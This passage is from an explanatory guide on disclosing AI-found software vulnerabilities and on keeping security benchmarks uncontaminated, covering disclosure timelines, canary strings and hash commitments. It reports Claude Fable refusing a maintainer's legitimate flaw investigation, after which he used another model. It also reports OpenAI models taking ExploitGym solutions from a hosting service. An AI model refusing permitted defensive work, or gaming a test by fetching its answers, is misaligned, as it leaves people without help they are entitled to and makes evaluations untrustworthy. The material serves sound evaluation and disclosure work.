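A maintainer's experience in August suggests that attackers may start much sooner. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. Someone using Claude Fable had found a flaw that let visitors request files outside the folder a server was meant to share. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes quietly posting a fix in public so that more people could review it. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's website received requests that matched the flaw.

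Madhavapeddy concludes that automated systems are watching public code. The timing is consistent with this, but automated scanners also try this common type of attack on websites at random, and Madhavapeddy doesn't say how often such requests arrived before the fix. Madhavapeddy also reports that an agent given only a rough idea of the problem found several related flaws and wrote a working exploit for a local test server in under a minute. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable had refused to help the maintainer investigate the flaw.

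### Releasing a fix safely

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. An evaluator who sends a fix to Larkpic's maintainers can therefore ask them to review it in a private branch, a copy of the code that only invited people can see, and then to publish the change and release the new version on the same day. In the invented timeline, this would have removed the two-week gap between the fix commit on 20 April and the release on 4 May.

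A private branch also lets the evaluator keep using the flaw to test models with a training cutoff in late April, without delaying the report. She has to keep her own copy of the fix private too, along with any test that comes with it.

The disadvantage of fixing a flaw in private is that fewer people can check the fix. Madhavapeddy posted the cohttp fix in public to get more reviewers, and the curl team now handles minor vulnerabilities in the open so that outsiders can help. That is reasonable for a flaw that does little harm, but for a serious one, a few trusted reviewers and a thorough set of variants are safer than a public request for help. Linux maintainers rule out private review for most flaws found with AI because they treat those flaws as already public.

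Releasing on the same day doesn't close the patch gap for a library like Larkpic, because each photo program that contains it still has to adopt the new version and send it to its own users. Madhavapeddy makes the same point about OCaml software, whose developers can't update other people's systems the way Google can update Chrome. This delay is a reason to hold back the proof of concept and the detailed explanation after the release, as Anthropic will normally do for 30 days.

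Holding back details still helps against attackers who can't work out the flaw from the fix. In an older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, Fang and colleagues found that a GPT-4 agent could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Withholding details helps much less against attackers whose model can read the fix directly. This is also true of closed-source software, since Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits from compiled updates. Once a fix is released, users' safety therefore depends mostly on how quickly they install it. Warning distributors early, as in the plan OpenAI drew up after the PHP flaws, can shorten that time.

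## Deciding what to publish and when to retire a test

Irregular points out that a discovery can't be reused as an uncontaminated test once somebody has disclosed it. Every fix and write-up therefore leaves fewer usable tests. Evaluators can slow this a little by choosing what they publish, but when a test item must be retired usually depends on what other people publish.

### How long a test item lasts

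Suppose an agent finds a flaw in Tidebook, the invented calendar server, that lets strangers delete other people's appointments. The evaluator follows the policy Anthropic applies to reports made in 2026, which gives maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and holds back full technical details for 45 days after the fix. The maintainers need all 90 days, so the evaluator publishes the details 135 days after the report.

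| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public can now read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | The agent finds the flaw | Nothing |
| 7 April | The evaluator reports it | Nothing |
| 22 June | The maintainers add the fix to the public code | The changed lines |
| 6 July | They release the new version and an advisory | A short description |
| 20 August | The evaluator publishes the full details | A complete explanation |

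A model with a training cutoff of 31 May can't have read anything about the flaw, so the evaluator can test it offline at any later date. A model with a cutoff of 30 June may have read the fix commit. One with a cutoff of 31 October may have read the complete explanation, and if it finds the flaw, nobody can tell whether it worked the problem out or remembered it.

The item can therefore no longer be used to test discovery in models trained after 22 June. By publishing nothing until 20 August, the evaluator protects users who haven't updated and keeps the clearest account of the flaw out of training data for two more months, but the flaw is already known.

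The first public trace of a flaw can appear long before the flaw gets an identifier, as with Larkpic. In early 2026 Anthropic described several flaws that Claude had found, some of which had no CVE. In a post to a public mailing list, Joe (2026) identified the commits that appeared to fix the flaws in OpenSC, cgif and GhostScript. The GhostScript commit referred to a bug report that was still private, and no released version contained the fix.

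A trace of a flaw, such as a patch, can predate the evaluator's report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 18 published findings that were patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Dating such flaws by the evaluator's report would make contaminated tests appear uncontaminated.

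Public text takes time to reach a released model, about six months by the estimate in the mailing-list discussion with Bachmeyer, though Stanley doubted that the delay was the same everywhere or would last. If an item stays private for *t* months and new models have cutoffs *g* months before their release, the item can test new models for about

*t* + *g* months.

The Tidebook flaw stayed private for almost three months, so with a six-month gap, a test based on it would last about nine months. A Linux flaw that falls under the kernel's rule for AI-found bugs becomes public almost immediately, so a test based on it would last only about six.

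### What evaluators can keep out of training data

Evaluators control their own write-ups, task files and transcripts. They usually protect task files by putting a canary string, a long random marker, in every file. Developers who honour the string exclude any file containing it from their training data.

Outsiders can also use the string to test whether a model may have trained on the benchmark. Nobody can guess 128 random bits, so a model that completes the string from its first few characters must have trained on some text that contained it. That text might only be a web page about the benchmark, though, and a model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the files. The string also doesn't protect a task once someone copies the task into a blog post and leaves the string out.

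There is little public evidence on whether developers honour canary strings, because they filter their training data internally. In one related case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft assessment against internal records. The model objected that a data-exclusion mechanism had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data, and Anthropic published the criticism. The mechanism may not have used canary strings, and one company's failures don't give a general rate. But if a developer can fail to exclude tests it means to exclude, a canary string isn't enough reason to count an item as uncontaminated.

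Encryption doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. An evaluator can put the files in an encrypted archive and post the password on the project's page, so that an automated scraper collects only unreadable data. People can then open the archive in a minute, but an agent with internet access can do the same, and the protection fails if even one user uploads an unencrypted copy.

A gated release goes further by requiring people to identify themselves and accept terms before downloading anything. This limits who has the files and helps trace a leak, but it depends on the security of the hosting service. OpenAI's models took ExploitGym solutions from one such service, Hugging Face.

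The narrowest release is to a single reviewer. Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic ran ExploitBench on its own models and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This gives readers some assurance without publishing every transcript. Transcripts need more care than scores because the transcript of a successful run contains a working solution and the reasoning that led to it.

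Evaluators can also publish the score now and the files once they have stopped using the test. But outsiders may then be unable to check the score until long after the decision that relied on it.

A summary can convey how serious a finding is. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, Irregular describes a phone flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, but doesn't name the phone or the faulty component. By contrast, the title of one finding that Anthropic has opened on its dashboard, CVE-2026-12340 in the encryption library wolfSSL, includes the file and line number, which would give away most of the answer in a discovery test. Even a vague summary makes flaws somewhat easier to find, as Madhavapeddy saw when an agent started from a rough idea of a problem and found several related flaws.

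### Text that evaluators don't control

None of these measures covers fix commits, advisories, CVE entries or third-party analyses. Maintainers have to publish the fix so that users can install it, and other projects then copy it. An evaluator can't put a canary string in all those copies. AI developers would also have little reason to honour one, because models learn to repair software from public fixes.

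A case from April 2026 suggests that an evaluator's silence can achieve little. Carlini and colleagues described a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers' programs on a shared cloud computer, but withheld the product's name because the flaw had no patch. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) shows that a public record of a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, appeared at 23:17 UTC on the day of their post. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, thanked Anthropic in its bulletin for reporting the Firecracker flaw. Both flaws let a program inside the virtual machine write to memory outside its proper area. They may well be the same flaw, though that is an inference, and if they are, the name stayed secret for less than a day.

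### Hash commitments

An evaluator who has to keep a finding secret can still prove later that she had it. In their April post, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hash commitments for reports and exploits they couldn't yet release. They used SHA-3-224, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a value of 224 bits, normally written as 56 letters and digits. For the Tidebook flaw, the evaluator would proceed as follows:

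1. She writes the report and saves the final version.
2. She runs SHA-3 on the file and gets its value.
3. She publishes the value somewhere that independently records the date, such as a public mailing list.
4. She keeps the file exactly as it is, because changing even a comma would give a completely different value.
5. Once the fix is out and users have had time to install it, she publishes the file. Anyone can run SHA-3 on it and compare the result with the value from step 3.

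This relies on two properties of SHA-3. Nobody can recover an unpredictable file from the value, so publishing the value doesn't reveal the flaw. Nobody can make two different files with the same value either, so the evaluator can't swap in another report later. Carlini and colleagues name only the first property, pre-image resistance, and say that the second holds for similar reasons, but the second is a separate property called collision resistance. Breaking it for SHA-3-224 by brute force would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

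A match proves that the evaluator had that exact file when the value became public. It doesn't prove that the file describes a real flaw, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their files could be empty. It also doesn't prove that a model found the flaw or that nobody else knew about it.

A commitment date is only as reliable as the record it comes from. Anthropic notes that the commitment dates in its public ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the value. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by about September, and that its reveal dates didn't match the days when findings appeared. To settle who had a finding first, a reader would need an independent copy of the ledger made at the time.

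Evaluators could also commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company guards against this by never removing a value from the ledger. Withdrawn entries stay visible, and Garrity counted 245 of them, compared with 202 marked as fixed. But if Anthropic takes back a finding's details after publishing them, it also withholds the file, so only people who saved a copy can still check it.

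#### Why a short document needs random text

A SHA-3 hash hides a file's contents only if nobody can guess them. Suppose the evaluator publishes the SHA-3 hash of a single line in a standard format that names a project, a source file and a type of flaw. With 10,000 projects, 1,000 source files in each and 50 types of flaw, there are 500 million possible lines. A computer that hashes a million lines a second could try them all in just over eight minutes, and the line with the matching hash would reveal where the flaw is.

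The evaluator can fix this by adding random text before computing the value. With 128 random bits, every possible line has 2¹²⁸ versions (about 3 × 10³⁸), so an attacker would have to try those as well. The evaluator keeps the random text and the report secret, then publishes both at the end.

Anthropic's ledger lists the fields in each document, which include the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of the proof of concept, but no random text. A long description is very hard to guess word for word, so most entries are probably safe. But the document records missing fields as empty, and an entry with little text would be easier to guess. Adding a random field would remove this risk with almost no extra work.

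#### Which commitments have been opened

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each value in the April post with a link to the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. The deadline was 20 August for a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of the post, and later for flaws reported afterwards. On 17 July the post still showed all 15 values and no documents.

By 2 November, the public findings on the dashboard included the same general kinds as those in the post, such as Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control and certificate-checking flaws in the cryptography libraries Botan and wolfSSL. But the dashboard listed fewer than 100 of the 230 CVE records issued for findings in the ledger. The others belonged to findings whose disclosure window was still open or whose record the issuing organisation hadn't yet published.

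Readers need the original reports and exploits to check the hash values in the April commitments. Opening a ledger entry for the same flaw doesn't open the April commitment, because the ledger applies a longer version of SHA-3 to a different document.

### Publishing in full or holding back

The first argument for full publication is that it helps defenders. Developers who copied Tidebook's code into another program can look for the same mistake once they know exactly what it was, and a one-line advisory may not give them enough detail.

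Publication also lets outsiders check claims. According to Anthropic's dashboard, outside security firms gave the same severity rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 findings. The full breakdown, which the company also published, shows that agreement was much lower for findings Claude rated critical. The firms agreed on 170 of those 302 findings, or 56%.

Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic says maintainers often apply their own rules, which Claude can't see. An overall agreement rate would not have shown this difference.

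Published examples also let other people repeat the work. Schneier on Security reports that AISLE used smaller, cheaper public models to replicate many of the examples Anthropic had published. This raises doubts about how exceptional Claude Mythos Preview was, though testers can learn from a published example which code to examine, and working that out is often the hardest part of finding a flaw.

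Shared benchmarks are the third benefit. Cheng and colleagues argue that misjudging a model has worse consequences as models improve, and that the field needs more good public benchmarks. They released the data and testing software for SCONE-bench along with their results, and gave up relatively little because the thefts in the benchmark were already public.

The argument for withholding details is that they also help attackers, many of whom can't work out an attack from the fix alone. Publishing transcripts could do more lasting harm, because a model trained on thousands of successful attacks might learn general methods as well as the answers to particular tasks. Evaluators can also release withheld material later, but they can't take back what they have published.

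But withholding information gives the company that holds it a great deal of power. Schneier on Security objects that Anthropic decides on its own which critical systems to defend first, and that people who had no say will suffer the consequences of anything it misses.

Much of this conflict is about timing, and different material can come out at different times.

| Material | Main readers | When to publish |
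|---|---|---|
| Hash of each report or private task | People who will check it later | Before the report or the test |
| Score, number of attempts and test conditions | Anyone who relies on the result | With the result |
| Affected versions and a short description | Users | With the fix |
| Full technical explanation | Defenders and researchers | After users have had time to update |
| Task files and answer keys | Other evaluators | When the test retires |
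| Transcripts | Reviewers | Privately at first, then on retirement with working attacks removed |

Under Anthropic's 2027 timelines, if maintainers take the whole deadline to fix a serious flaw, its full explanation would be published 60 days after the report instead of 135. Defenders and researchers would get the details sooner, with little harm to the test, because the fix has already ended the test's usefulness for later models.

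### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A schedule built around a patch doesn't suit weaknesses that have no quick fix. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

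The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code won't remove them. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to others, such as the post-quantum standards. These rest on different mathematics, and the companies say they are unaffected. Both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, so even they would need longer than the 30 or 45 days in Anthropic's new disclosure policy.

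Anthropic handled two earlier cryptographic results differently. In July 2026, it published attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately shortened version of the widely used cipher AES, after telling HAWK's designers in June. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication endangered nobody, and it let other cryptographers examine the work. They could test the HAWK attack by running it on a weakened version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the key.

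Outsiders can't do the same with the December findings, because they have only the word of the companies and the government that the weaknesses are real and pose no immediate threat. Secrecy also left room for alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent, but this too relies on the companies' account.

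Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, wrote that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she favours continued research with careful disclosure. The companies cite the argument to support testing their models' cryptographic abilities.

Withholding the methods may delay attackers for only a limited time, because two companies found weaknesses separately and acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. The delay is still valuable if people use it to switch. Full publication now would give attackers a method before most users had a defence.

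Withholding the methods is easier to justify than leaving outsiders with nothing to check. The companies could publish hash commitments, with random text added, that would later let them show what they knew by December 2026. They could also let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with the assessment. The joint statement includes neither measure and sets no date for publishing the methods.

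The weaknesses remain largely uncontaminated as test material while the methods are secret. But models trained on the news will have a small hint about where to look, because news reports have revealed that some widely used cryptography has a mathematical weakness that the post-quantum standards don't share.

### When to retire an item

An evaluator should record each item's first public date, with a link to the trace, and search for earlier traces before every round of tests. The record should also list related flaws, because the fix for one can reveal another with the same cause. The evaluator can then group the items separately for each model. The following invented results are for a model with a cutoff of 31 October 2026, tested offline in January 2027.

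| First public trace | Items | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| After the cutoff | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| On or before the cutoff | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| All items | 100 | 51 | 51% |

The model solved 16 of the 50 items it can't have read about, so its score for discovery is 32%. The overall score of 51% would greatly overstate its ability to find unknown flaws. The 38-point gap between old and new items is too large to be chance, but memory needn't explain all of it, since flaws that other people find and fix early may be easier.

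An item with no public trace on the test date may have one by the time the next model appears, so the evaluator has to regroup the items for each model. She should retire an item from discovery testing once its first public date falls before the cutoff of every model she still expects to test.

The *t* + *g* estimate also shows how many replacements she needs. To keep *N* items in use, she has to add about

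*N* / (*t* + *g*)

new ones a month. With 40 items that each last nine months, that is four or five. If developers shortened the gap between cutoff and release from six months to two, each item would last five months and she would need eight.

Evaluators may also have to retire many test items at once if the flaws they use are published together. According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic will start publishing overdue findings under its new policy on 1 January 2027, even if the flaws remain unfixed.

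Test items can also stop being useful without any leak. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks in Irregular's Atomic suite at least once and averaged 100% in two of the suite's three areas, so those two areas can't show whether a later model is better. Irregular also warns that an attack that once took exceptional skill can become routine as new techniques and tools become public. This is another reason to rerun older models alongside newer ones.

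A retired item is still useful. Irregular notes that benchmarks which strong models have mastered can be used to confirm that a model has reached a given level, detect when a new version has got worse, and compare smaller models. The Tidebook flaw could be used to test whether a model can build an exploit from a public description or write a fix.

Once the fix is out and users have had time to install it, the evaluator can publish the item as practice material. She should include the task files, the answer key, the first public date and the random text that opens the hash commitment. Other people can then look for mistakes in the task, and she can correct any scores those mistakes affected.
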